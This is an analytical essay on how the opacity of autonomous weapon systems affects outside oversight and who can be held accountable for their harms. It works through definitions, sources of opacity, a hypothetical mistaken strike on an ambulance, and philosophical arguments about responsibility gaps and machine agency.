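# Opacity of autonomous military systems to outside oversight, and who can be held accountable for what they do

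## Kinds of opacity and what accountability requires

Autonomous weapon systems identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once a person has activated them. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) traces the debate about them to the early 2000s. The debate became much more active in 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a policy on autonomy in weapons and Human Rights Watch published a report against "killer robots". Much of it concerns who is accountable for a strike when no person chose the target.

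The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, judges that the vehicle on the screen is a lawful target, and fires. If the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, investigators can look for a person who saw it and the moment she decided to fire. An autonomous munition may instead fly to an area, lose its data link to jamming, and keep searching until its sensors detect something that fits a "generalized target profile", a term from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quoted in AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability*. Its operator chose an area and a type of target but may not know what the munition will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in a November 2026 explainer.

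The munition's operator can no longer see the attack or call it off. Operators often lose both abilities at once, because one radio link carries the pictures they receive and the commands they send. But an operator could lose only one, and be able to abort an attack without knowing what the weapon is aiming at, or see the attack clearly without being able to stop it.

### Who intervenes, and when

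Military writing describes three arrangements for the human role. Under human approval ("in the loop"), the system waits for a person to agree to the next step. This group includes decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. Under human supervision ("on the loop"), the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. With no human intervention ("out of the loop"), nobody steps in after the system is activated.

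The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" can suggest more human control than there is. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a person in either role may understand the system poorly, be unable to monitor every step, be too slow, or defer to the machine out of habit (automation bias). The Pentagon's description of the human role is also changing. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine. In the new text, the Pentagon anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always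 in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, found no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums, though the UN expert group on the subject reached consensus later that year on elements of a possible instrument. In the US debate, people also routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive, so the US definitions may soon change.

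Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve official definitions issued between 2012 and 2020. Seven of them show how much the definitions differ, and on which points.

| Definition | What makes the system autonomous | Must it be beyond human control? | Learning or unpredictability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, 2012 | Selects and engages targets after activation with no further operator input | No: it includes weapons that an operator can override | No mention |
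| ICRC, 2016 | Selects and attacks targets without human intervention | No | No mention |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Selects and engages targets that fit preset criteria, after a human decision to deploy | Yes: nobody can stop the attack after launch | No mention |
| France, 2016 | Moves, adapts, targets and fires with no human validation | Yes: no link of any kind to the chain of command | Probably self-learning, hence unpredictable |
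| China, 2018 | Carries out the whole task without human intervention, whatever the conditions | Yes: nobody can terminate it | Learns in ways that exceed human expectations |
| UK, 2018 | Understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses a course of action | No: oversight may still be present | Individual actions may be unpredictable |
| NATO, undated | Decides and acts towards goals within set parameters (any system, weapon or not) | No | Potentially unpredictable |

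The same weapon can be autonomous under one of these definitions and not under another. The jammed munition was an autonomous weapon under the US definition even while its link still worked. Under the French definition, any link to the chain of command excludes it, and under the Chinese definition, so does an off switch. A government can therefore support a ban on "autonomous weapons" as it defines them and still build most of the weapons its critics mean by the term. Taddeo and Blanchard make this complaint about the British definition in particular, since no current system understands a commander's intent and none is likely to soon.

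Taddeo and Blanchard's main correction is that autonomy and lack of control are separate properties. Automation makes human intervention unnecessary without making human control impossible, so a fully autonomous weapon can still operate under supervision. Their definition sets a lower threshold than the British or French ones. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can, at minimum, change its own internal state (its configuration at a given moment) to pursue a goal in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to adapt, which means changing the rules by which it moves from one state to the next. Its deployers must intend it to exert physical force, and it must be able to "identify, select or attack" a target unaided. A landmine doesn't qualify because it only reacts to a trigger. Rule-based and learning systems can both qualify,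 but Taddeo and Blanchard see adaptation as the source of much of the unpredictability and the difficulty in assigning responsibility. The "or" in their wording is awkward because, read literally, it could include a weapon that only identifies targets while a person selects and fires, which blurs the line between autonomous weapons and decision support.

### Four sources of opacity

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how or why it produced an action, so the same system can be opaque to a judge but not to its engineers. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which dealt with civilian systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguished opacity caused by deliberate company or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by machine learning itself. For weapons, it helps to classify opacity by whether the obstacle lies in the model, the operation, the institution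 or the supplier.

Training a neural network sets a very large number of numerical weights, which no one writes or can read as reasons for what the network does. If the network mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, its engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to say what about the tractor caused the error. This kind of opacity affects the operator, the commander, the investigator, the court and even the developer. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could follow any one part of it but not all of it, or not before a retrained version replaces it a few weeks later. It is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. One of their examples is software allowed to rewrite itself during operation, so that afterwards nobody can establish with certainty what code was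 running.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) concludes that users can never deploy an opaque system with complete confidence in how it will behave, and predicts that many existing systems may never become transparent. Autonomy alone does not make a system opaque, though. A defensive gun that fires at incoming objects by fixed rules acts without a person, but an engineer can write those rules down.

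Opacity can also come from the conditions of an operation, as when a munition has no communications link or an interceptor has to fire faster than anyone could follow. The operator and the commander then cannot see what the system is doing for as long as the attack lasts. An investigator may later see more than they did, provided that a record survives the explosion. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, reports that the US National Academies distinguish "display transparency", a real-time view of what the system is doing, from "explainability", which gives the reasons afterwards. A dead link removes display transparency but does not affect whether anyone can reconstruct the reasons later.

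Military secrecy extends to some unclassified documents. The Pentagon has not released its revised targeting doctrine, although it is unclassified, and the only public edition dates from 2018. (The directive that sets US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is public.) This secrecy shuts out courts, legislatures, the public and other states, even though the operator may see the system clearly. The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for an opaque model inside a secret programme. Patel (2025) reviews Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* and identifies a damaging consequence: members of Congress may not know why a weapon failed, how much autonomy it had or what part it played in civilian deaths, and so may not know which incidents to ask about.

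Marijan concedes that too much openness could show an adversary how to poison a system's data or interfere with its operation. But Patel's example of the US court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance shows that secret material can be partly released when a legislature insists on it. Congress required the government to review that court's important opinions for declassification, and the public learned a good deal from the redacted versions about programmes that had long been hidden.

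Suppliers are the remaining source of opacity. Suppose a contractor trains a target-recognition model and delivers working software but keeps the source code and training data. Military commanders and the government lawyers who must judge whether an operation is legal then cannot inspect how the model works, and anyone who depends on them for information knows even less. Deeks warns, in Patel's account, that companies might resist sharing data or algorithms even with the government that is paying them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats proprietary opacity as the simplest kind because somebody chose it, so a law that compels disclosure or gives auditors access can remove it. Firms answer that publishing one system's source code may expose weaknesses in others, an argument that *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) counts among those that make secrecy look normal. That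 argument is much stronger against publication than against confidential inspection.

Real weapons combine these obstacles. A court that wins access to classified files may find that the contractor kept the code, and if it gets the code, it may find a model that nobody can interpret. Legislation can do a lot to reduce secrecy by the military and its contractors. It can't make a neural network interpretable, but it can forbid a military to use one for a given task.

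### Control, oversight and answering for harm

External control is the ability of a person outside the system to redirect, limit or stop it while it operates. External oversight is the ability of people other than the user (investigators, courts, legislatures, other states) to examine the system and its record. Control matters during the attack, and oversight matters mostly before and after. A military can have plenty of one and none of the other. Marijan observes that armed forces tend to understand transparency as "internal transparency", meaning that their own operators know how a system works, and that it is unclear how willing they are to open systems to outsiders. Internal transparency helps with control, but it doesn't enable a foreign court or a bereaved family to examine the system or its record.

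Responsibility and accountability also differ. A person is responsible for an outcome when their relation to it makes it fitting to blame, punish or charge them. They are accountable when they must answer to someone who can demand an explanation and impose a consequence. A commander who orders a massacre that nobody ever investigates is responsible but not accountable. A minister who resigns over a strike she could not have foreseen has been accountable, though she may not deserve any blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions. Official texts can leave both responsibility and accountability vague. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Patel objects that it doesn't explain "appropriate" or specify who is answerable if a system breaks the law of war.

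In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, says opacity makes it harder for users to understand a system, and therefore to predict outcomes and answer for them. It proposes explicability, a principle from civilian technology ethics that a system's inner workings should be intelligible. In some areas, civilian law and policy already require systems to be explicable and include explicability in the remedy for people harmed by automated data processing. Article 36 argues that making explicability a legal rule for weapons would prohibit some kinds of system outright, give national weapon reviews a standard to test against, and help courts judge the use of systems that remained lawful.

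This is demanding. Article 36 has also set a more modest standard for users, saying in a 2021 podcast that they need not be programmers but do need to understand a weapon's effects, and that weapons too unpredictable for that should be banned. Predictability, meaning how well people can foresee a system's behaviour in given conditions, differs from explainability, meaning how far anyone can state the reasons for an output in usable terms. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes a similar pair of properties and asks that military AI have both. Wood, in earlier work that Marijan discusses, thinks a commander can do without explanations so long as she knows when the system will work and when it won't. An Israeli colonel whom Marijan quotes was sometimes content with traceability, the ability to reconstruct the steps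 behind an action.

Wood seems right about the person launching the weapon, since we let soldiers fire missiles whose guidance software they cannot explain. But Marijan's reply is strong when applied to investigators, who without some explanation cannot tell whether the system malfunctioned or a person made a criminal decision. *Brokerage in the Black Box* tries to avoid this problem by basing accountability on rigorous, auditable procedures more than on insight into the model. Such procedures could show that a military tested carelessly, but they would be less help in showing why this particular bus was hit. Explicability also has a limit, since the army that owns a weapon can understand it fully while no one else does.

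Loss of control and opacity are not new, and neither is especially puzzling alone. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but the gunner chose where to aim it and anyone with the firing tables can check her work. Wood and Rebera describe the opposite case, in which a security service's opaque software flags an unarmed man as a threat, but a person reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same software were in a weapon beyond radio range, the error would become an attack that nobody could halt, and its cause might be impossible to identify. Why should that combination raise a question about responsibility that the shell and the flagging software do not? Would making the weapon transparent to its commander or to a court only improve the evidence, or would it change whether the weapon counts, morally and legally, as a tool or an agent, and as a lawful or prohibited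 means of attack?

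## The moral argument: responsibility without control or understanding

We can blame a gunner for a badly aimed shell, and we can blame a guard who shoots an unarmed man because software flagged him. Both meet the two conditions for blame that most philosophers accept. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise and that doing so would have changed the outcome. A driver whose brakes fail without warning doesn't meet it. The knowledge condition is that the person knew what they were doing, or could reasonably have found out. A nurse who injects the contents of a mislabelled vial doesn't meet this condition, unless she skipped a check that would have caught the mistake.

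When an autonomous munition loses its radio link, its operator can no longer intervene, which weakens the control condition. When it uses a neural network to recognize targets, she may be unable to foresee what it will treat as a target, which weakens the knowledge condition. Neither condition disappears completely, since somebody chose to launch the weapon and knew something about it. She may have known only that it sometimes hits the wrong thing, or also how often it does so in conditions like these, or even why. Opacity almost always prevents her from knowing why, and the moral debate is largely about whether it also prevents her from knowing how often.

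### An ambulance in the search area

In a hypothetical case, a commander has reports of truck-mounted rocket launchers moving through farmland that most civilians have left. At two in the afternoon, she launches a munition to search a six-by-five-kilometre area for up to forty minutes and attack any launcher it finds. It identifies targets with a neural network trained on images of such trucks. The network's weights are fixed, so it doesn't learn in flight. The commander has a video feed and an abort button. After nine minutes, enemy jamming cuts the link, and the munition keeps searching, as its specification requires. Twenty-two minutes later, it dives on an ambulance with a ladder and two long equipment tubes on the roof, killing two medics and their patient. Nobody can establish why the network classified the ambulance as a launcher, though the tubes are the likely cause.

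The weapon in this argument closely resembles a real project. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, described a US Air Force project for a turbine-powered munition that would search an area of 33 square miles, recognise targets by laser radar and choose one of three warhead settings. He also expected enemies to jam the links between such weapons and their supervisors, and thought this would push militaries towards weapons that need no supervision.

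The firm that designed the munition controlled the training images, the confidence level at which the munition attacks, and the warnings in the manual. It ran 300 trials, all in desert, and recorded no attacks on the wrong vehicle. The firm couldn't have found the weakness by reading the network's weights, but it could have asked people in farming country, learned that vehicles there carry long objects on their roofs, and tested for that.

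The commander controlled the decision to launch, the size of the rectangle, the forty minutes and, until the jamming began, the abort button. She could have known that a road to a hospital crossed the area and that the enemy was likely to jam her. The manual included a warning that the munition "may misidentify vehicles", but not how often this happened or that every trial had taken place in desert.

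The state that bought the munition controlled more than either of them, though years earlier. Its officials required the munition to keep searching after losing its link, when they could have required it to ditch in a field. They accepted the desert trials as sufficient and signed a contract that left the network and the training data with the firm. They had the trial report, so they could have known that nobody had measured the error rate on farmland.

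At the moment of the strike, nobody could see the ambulance through the munition's sensors or stop the attack. But everyone involved had made an earlier choice with some idea of the danger.

### How Matthias and Sparrow reach the gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines upset our ordinary way of assigning blame. His premise is that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. He treats this knowledge as part of control rather than as a separate condition. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies how the device will behave and passes control to the operator through the manual, which lets the operator predict what the device will do. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, we hold him responsible. If the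 candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

Learning machines have no such fixed specification, and Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control as the technology advances. A programmer who writes every line of code can find any error and is responsible for it. If she trains a neural network instead, she can only feed it test patterns and watch the output. If the network keeps learning while in use, her test results go out of date, and mistakes become a normal part of how it improves. If the machine also moves around on its own, she may hear of a fault too late to intervene. His examples here include the targeting systems of military missiles. Matthias concludes that neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to be fairly blamed. He also thinks society can't do without these machines, so it has to deal with this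 gap in responsibility.

The munition in the ambulance case is only partly beyond human control. Its weights don't change in flight, so trials can reveal something about how it will behave. Matthias answers in a footnote about lifts that even if 97% of them run within 1% of their best performance, the figure doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. This seems too quick, because we often blame people on the strength of statistics. A drunk driver doesn't know whether she will hit anyone, but we blame her because she knew that driving drunk makes it much more likely. The claim that we can't do without the machines is also weaker for weapons than for lifts and medical diagnosis, because a commander can usually decline to launch.

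One of Matthias's own examples raises a further difficulty. A technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a twenty-minute signal delay, and the rover drops into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and society bears the cost. If that is acceptable for a rover, it is unclear why somebody must be responsible for the ambulance.

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, answers with the just war premise that those who kill in war owe their enemies at least enough respect for someone to accept responsibility for the decision to take their lives. He argues that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. Rules such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians also require people who are bound by them, and nobody can be prosecuted if no culprit can be identified. Himmelreich (2019), who goes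 on to reject the gap argument, says this premise echoes Michael Walzer's remark that justice in war needs "responsible men and women". Sparrow allows for accidents, so his condition rules out a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills. He thinks anti-personnel mines already violate it.

He then considers who could be held responsible. The programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander isn't responsible either once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence but don't determine what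 it does. That leaves the machine, which we can't punish because it can't suffer in a way we would recognise as punishment. So deploying the weapon is unfair either to the people it kills, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer who is blamed for something she didn't control.

Sparrow makes a large concession in the step about the commander, which is the step that matters for the ambulance. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that we can't reliably predict what it will do, he says, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander remains responsible when it kills the wrong people. She escapes responsibility only if the weapon has something like ends of its own. (Whether any machine could have them is a separate question.) Sparrow's example is an aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too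 great a burden. The munition that hit the ambulance had no reasons of that kind and simply misclassified a vehicle. By Sparrow's standard, the commander is therefore responsible for the medics' deaths, and there is no responsibility gap.

But the comparison with artillery assumes that the commander knows roughly what she is risking. An artillery officer can look up how far her shells are likely to stray, but nobody had measured how often this munition errs over farmland. The ambulance case therefore supports a version of the gap argument that depends on what people can know and doesn't require the machine to have any freedom. It is fair to blame someone for a killing only if she foresaw, or should have foreseen, a risk of that kind. Opaque weapons fail in ways that nobody foresaw or could have foreseen. If somebody must be responsible for every killing in war, we shouldn't use them. Porter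 (2021) likewise sees unforeseen harms as the threat to the common-sense view that humans are responsible for what autonomous systems do. The knowledge problem arises even when a person has full control. Sparrow himself touches on it when he asks whether a pilot is responsible for shooting at an aircraft that software has wrongly marked as hostile.

### Control through the order to launch

Himmelreich disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He understands control in terms of dependence. Roughly, a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from her order and would not occur without it, and if this holds across relevantly similar situations. She doesn't need to steer the weapon. The argument covers only commanders who have a real choice about whether to launch, where launching risks harm and not launching doesn't.

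The commander easily meets half of the test, because the munition would have killed nobody had she not launched it. The other half is harder to meet, because her order doesn't reliably produce dead medics. The munition might have flown past if the tubes had been inside the vehicle or the light had been different. However, her order reliably produces an armed machine searching thirty square kilometres for anything that resembles a launcher. How much control we credit her with depends on how finely we describe the outcome and which situations we count as similar, and Himmelreich leaves the definition of similarity aside. The broad description seems fairer, because nobody thinks a man who fires blindly into a crowd is excused because he doesn't control whom he hits.

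This reply doesn't require the commander to know anything, since Himmelreich explicitly sets the knowledge condition aside. Dependence is a fact about what would have happened, whether or not she was aware of it, so she has control even if nobody can estimate the munition's error rate. The reply therefore works better against Sparrow than against the version of the argument based on knowledge. A host who serves poisoned wine from a sealed bottle also has control in Himmelreich's sense, because no guest would have died if he had left it corked, but we don't blame him unless he had some reason to suspect the bottle.

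Himmelreich also doubts that responsibility gaps are always a problem. Animals aren't responsible for what they do, and it isn't obvious that every harm an animal causes leaves a troubling gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) shift the diagnosis, in the words of their title, "from responsibility gaps to control gaps". On this view, the people in the ambulance case released a weapon without the control they ought to have had over it. That would be wrong even if nobody ended up being blamed, and even if the munition had hit a real launcher.

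This view of the case is attractive because it identifies things people can fix before a launch. Officials could have required the munition to ditch itself when the link failed, without any insight into the neural network. But an off switch closes only part of the gap. If the link had held and the commander's screen had shown a small grey vehicle and a box labelled "launcher, 94%", she could have aborted the strike but would have had no reason to. To exercise control, she has to know enough to tell when to intervene, so a lack of understanding can become a lack of control even when the link works.

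If nobody can estimate the risk, there is a stronger case that a control gap exists, because failing to measure how a weapon behaves is one way of failing to control it. But the medics' families would still want to know who should have closed the gap, and showing that it exists doesn't answer that question.

### Risks that civilians could accept

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that using a weapon can be permissible even if nobody is to blame for some of the deaths it causes. Their first example is a bridge, which engineers must build to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes. An inspector must check their work, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, we blame the driver. If the concrete contains too much sand, we blame the engineer and probably the inspector. But if a once-in-300-years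 flood destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that morality or law requires the "tolerance level".

A weapon's tolerance level includes how reliably it must attack only combatants. Authorities have to set and enforce that level, engineers have to build the weapon to meet it, and commanders have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which the level was set. If they all do so and the weapon still kills a civilian, the death may be nobody's fault. Even then, someone may owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect of a medicine that it was right to sell.

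One objection is that drivers choose to use bridges and benefit from them, whereas civilians in a war zone never agreed to have autonomous weapons overhead. Simpson and Müller take this seriously because they share Sparrow's view that the total benefit to others isn't enough to justify harming some people. They show what a fair change in risk looks like with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. These are some of the policies they compare.

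| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and reduce it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

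Protecting most people by making a million others five times more likely to die saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it endangers some people to make others safer. Removing the risk for half the population is also unequal, but everyone ends up safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can also make everyone safer, though unequally. The side that uses them spares its own soldiers, and enemy civilians also benefit if the weapons are more accurate than soldiers. As far as risk is concerned, the weapons are acceptable only if a force that includes them exposes those civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk is as low as technology allows.

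The commander doesn't have to know why the munition makes mistakes, then, but somebody has to know how often. Suppose that crewed aircraft hunting launchers hit a protected vehicle in one attack out of every 100. A munition with the same error rate would get through 300 trials without a mistake about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So even in desert, the munition's 300 clean trials are only fairly good evidence that it makes fewer such mistakes than the aircraft, and over farmland they may be no evidence at all. Simpson and Müller don't claim to know whether *r*₂ will turn out lower, and report that roboticists disagree. They are most hopeful about air combat, the sea, space and nearly empty land, and about targets such as armoured vehicles with distinctive heat and shape signatures. They also suggest hunting the gun-carrying pick-ups of Islamic State in Syria, which seems much riskier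 because the weapon could mistake a long object in the back of a civilian pick-up for a gun.

The requirement that *r*₂ be as low as technology allows is stricter than it looks. A munition that ditches itself when it loses its link was feasible and would have spared the ambulance. The state could reply that such a munition would be useless against an enemy with jammers, and Simpson and Müller would then need to say whether "feasible" means technically possible or possible without making the weapon useless. Their comparison with human forces also assumes that the humans would have made the same attacks. If air defences were too strong for crewed aircraft that afternoon, the alternative to the munition was no attack, and the medics' risk from an attack would have been close to zero. Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons may make war too easy to start, but they treat this as a separate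 objection. It would be better to count it within *r*₂, because a civilian's risk depends on the number of attacks as well as their accuracy.

This reply no longer justifies the launch when nobody can estimate *r*₂. Simpson and Müller want governments to license autonomous weapons only after thorough testing, and they blame public authorities for killings that result from a failure to regulate. On their view, officials who accepted desert trials for a weapon they would use over farmland would be hard to excuse. The tolerance argument therefore protects only people who field a well-measured weapon.

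### Sharing accountability across institutions

Perhaps we should not look for one person who satisfies both conditions. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a paper from the US Naval Academy's centre for ethical leadership, starts with institutions and asks how they should divide up the consequences of a failure. Its main reason is that it would be unfair to put the whole burden on a commander if a drone clearing a room fires on someone within a split second, using sensors she can't interpret. It also argues that military institutions shape what soldiers can see and do by choosing their tools and training. It adds that some of what matters, such as protecting civilians from arbitrary power, depends on institutions as well as on the virtue of individual soldiers.

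On this view, we should ask how each person should be held to account, not only whether they are responsible. Criminal punishment, civil liability, damage to a career and public disgrace are different ways of doing this, and institutions can apply them to different people. To divide them fairly, we imagine agreeing on the rules before knowing who we will be, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. If we might turn out to be either the lieutenant who launches the weapon or the contractor, we wouldn't agree to make the lieutenant carry all the blame for the weapon's design, or to make the contractor answer for everything the lieutenant does. After the ambulance strike, the firm might pay the families, the commander might lose a promotion if she ignored the hospital road, and the officials who approved the desert trials might lose their jobs.

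This reply requires the least knowledge from the commander. It also works fairly well when nobody can estimate the risk, because the firm can be required to compensate the victims of every mistaken strike without anyone knowing the error rate. Investigators still have to find out who decided what. The families receive accountability, which may not be the responsibility that Sparrow thinks they are owed. They would learn who pays but might never learn why the system mistook the ambulance for a launcher. A rich state could also treat the payments as a running cost and keep launching, so agreeing on who pays can't by itself make a launch permissible.

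The paper ends with an anecdote that bears on what the procuring state could have known. Its author, who teaches military ethics to midshipmen and officers, has seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to rehearse tactical decisions. These simulations indirectly influence doctrine and procurement, but they contain no civilians. A state that buys weapons with the help of such models has no estimate of *r*₂ because nobody has tried to produce one, so it would be odd to let that state plead ignorance.

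### Fielding the weapon as the culpable act

That thought leads to the most direct answer to the gap argument, which is to blame people for deciding to use a weapon they knew they didn't understand. Simpson and Müller's reply to Sparrow's comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers supports this answer. Sparrow had argued that child soldiers act too independently for their commanders to control them, yet are too immature to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group that has abducted children in and around Uganda, is clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out, along with the adults who helped him arm them. In the same way, a person who gives a learner the car keys and lets her drive off alone is negligent. The learner's near-competence doesn't excuse him, because he should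 have taken it into account.

Opacity can then count against the commander. Someone who drives blindfolded doesn't know what she will hit, and it would be absurd for her to offer this as an excuse, because she knew that she couldn't see. She doesn't need to know the error rate or the reasons behind it. She only needs to know that lives are at stake and that neither she nor anyone advising her can say how great the danger is. So this reply survives when nobody can estimate the risk, and in a sense it depends on that. (Whether such a launch is also a crime depends on legal tests of intent and recklessness, which are narrower.)

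Wood and Rebera, writing in July 2026, apply a similar idea to commanders, who they say should by default not deploy an opaque system. A commander who lacks even a minimal understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it might make shouldn't deploy it at all. If she understands it a little, she should first look for a system with predictable rules, pass tasks to subordinates or quickly learn more. If she still deploys it, she should set tight limits on where and for how long it operates. They allow an exception because they see judgment as a limited resource. A commander facing attacks on several fronts may see that she will soon be too exhausted to decide anything well. Giving an opaque system some tasks, such as intercepting incoming missiles, may then be the more responsible choice. They say this may redistribute responsibility but never eliminates it.

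The limits on place and time are the best part of this advice, because they work even if nobody understands the network. Confining the munition to a rectangle with no road in it would have kept it away from the ambulance, however the network classified the roof tubes. The exception is less convincing, because it requires a commander under great strain to judge how much judgment she has left, which exhausted people do badly. Wood and Rebera's safeguard is that her superiors should know her well enough to take the decision away from her. That may work in a unit whose members have served together for years, but it is much less likely to work when her superiors are as overloaded as she is, as in Wood and Rebera's own example.

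Tracing blame back to the launch leaves unclear exactly what the commander is to blame for. If a hundred commanders take the same gamble and one munition hits an ambulance, we can say that the unlucky commander is responsible for three deaths, or that all hundred are guilty of the same recklessness and one had terrible luck. Himmelreich considers the complaint that tracing makes commanders only indirectly responsible for what the weapon does, and answers that if this is a problem, it has little to do with autonomous weapons. This answer seems right, because on a tracing theory all responsibility runs back to something the person directly controlled, so the gunner's responsibility is no less indirect than the commander's.

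The reply is weaker when the commander doesn't know that she is blindfolded. The commander in our example had read a manual with a vague warning, and she may have assumed, as people do with equipment from their own side, that somebody had tested the munition properly. If that assumption was reasonable, most of the blame moves to the officials who knew about the desert trials and didn't tell her. If the firm hid the trial conditions from the officials as well, the blame moves to the firm. Secrecy within an army or a contract can therefore shift blame from the person kept uninformed to whoever withheld the information. The blame would disappear only if everyone was reasonably mistaken, which is unlikely.

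In another version of the case, nobody did anything wrong. The firm had tested the munition over farmland with every roof load it could think of, the state had published the error rate and compared it with that of crewed aircraft, and the commander had checked the roads. The munition then hits an ambulance because of a pattern in the paintwork that no tester had imagined. This is a real responsibility gap if Sparrow's premise holds for every single death. But he makes room for accidents, and a rare one of this kind looks more like the flood that brings down the bridge than like killings by a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

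After a munition strikes one ambulance, everyone who fires that type knows, or should know, that it can mistake an ambulance for a launcher, so ignorance is no longer much of an excuse for a second strike. But this holds only if somebody finds out what happened. If the munition destroys its own records, or the army keeps the investigation secret from the next unit to fire one, even a tenth commander can honestly claim not to have known about the risk, as the first did.

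## How transparency changes whether a system counts as a tool or an agent

Blaming people for launching a weapon they don't understand treats the weapon as a tool, like a shell. If the munition that hit the ambulance counted as an agent, the commander would look less like a gunner and more like an officer whose subordinate did wrong, or the owner of a dog that bit someone. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a machine can be an agent under one description and not under another, depending on how much of its workings the description includes. If they are right, opening a weapon's code to inspection could change whether the weapon counts as an agent, as well as what we know about it.

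### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders call the set of features that an observer takes into account a "level of abstraction". A mechanic and an economist can describe the same car, one by the state of its engine and the other by its resale value, without either being wrong. At a given level, something is an agent if it has three properties. It is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other. The other two are familiar from Taddeo and Blanchard's definition of an autonomous weapon: it is autonomous if it can change its own state without a stimulus from outside, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it does so. (Taddeo and Blanchard make adaptability optional.)

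Their example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Menace plays noughts and has a matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions in which it might have to move. The coloured beads in each box stand for the squares it could play. The operator opens the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays that square. If Menace loses, the operator takes away one bead for each move it made, which makes those moves less likely next time. The operator doubles the bead for each move after a draw and quadruples it after a win, and after enough games Menace never loses.

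Someone who watches Menace play only one game sees a machine that responds to its opponent and picks its own moves, so it is interactive and autonomous. But one game is too short to show any learning. Someone who watches a long series of games without seeing the boxes notices that the play improves, as if Menace were changing the rule by which it chooses moves. At this level Menace is also adaptable, and therefore an agent. Someone who can see the boxes and read the instructions finds that the rule never changes. The operator always draws a bead and then adds or removes beads according to the result. Only the number of beads changes, so at this level Menace isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

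The munition in the ambulance case doesn't learn in flight, so a commander who watches one flight is like the person who watches one game. Suppose, though, that the firm retrains the network every few weeks and the army receives only the finished munitions. Over a year, officers may notice that a type of munition has started to attack grain silos, which it used to ignore. To the army, the type then looks adaptable, like Menace over many games. An engineer at the firm sees one fixed procedure for adjusting weights, so she considers the type no more an agent than the matchboxes.

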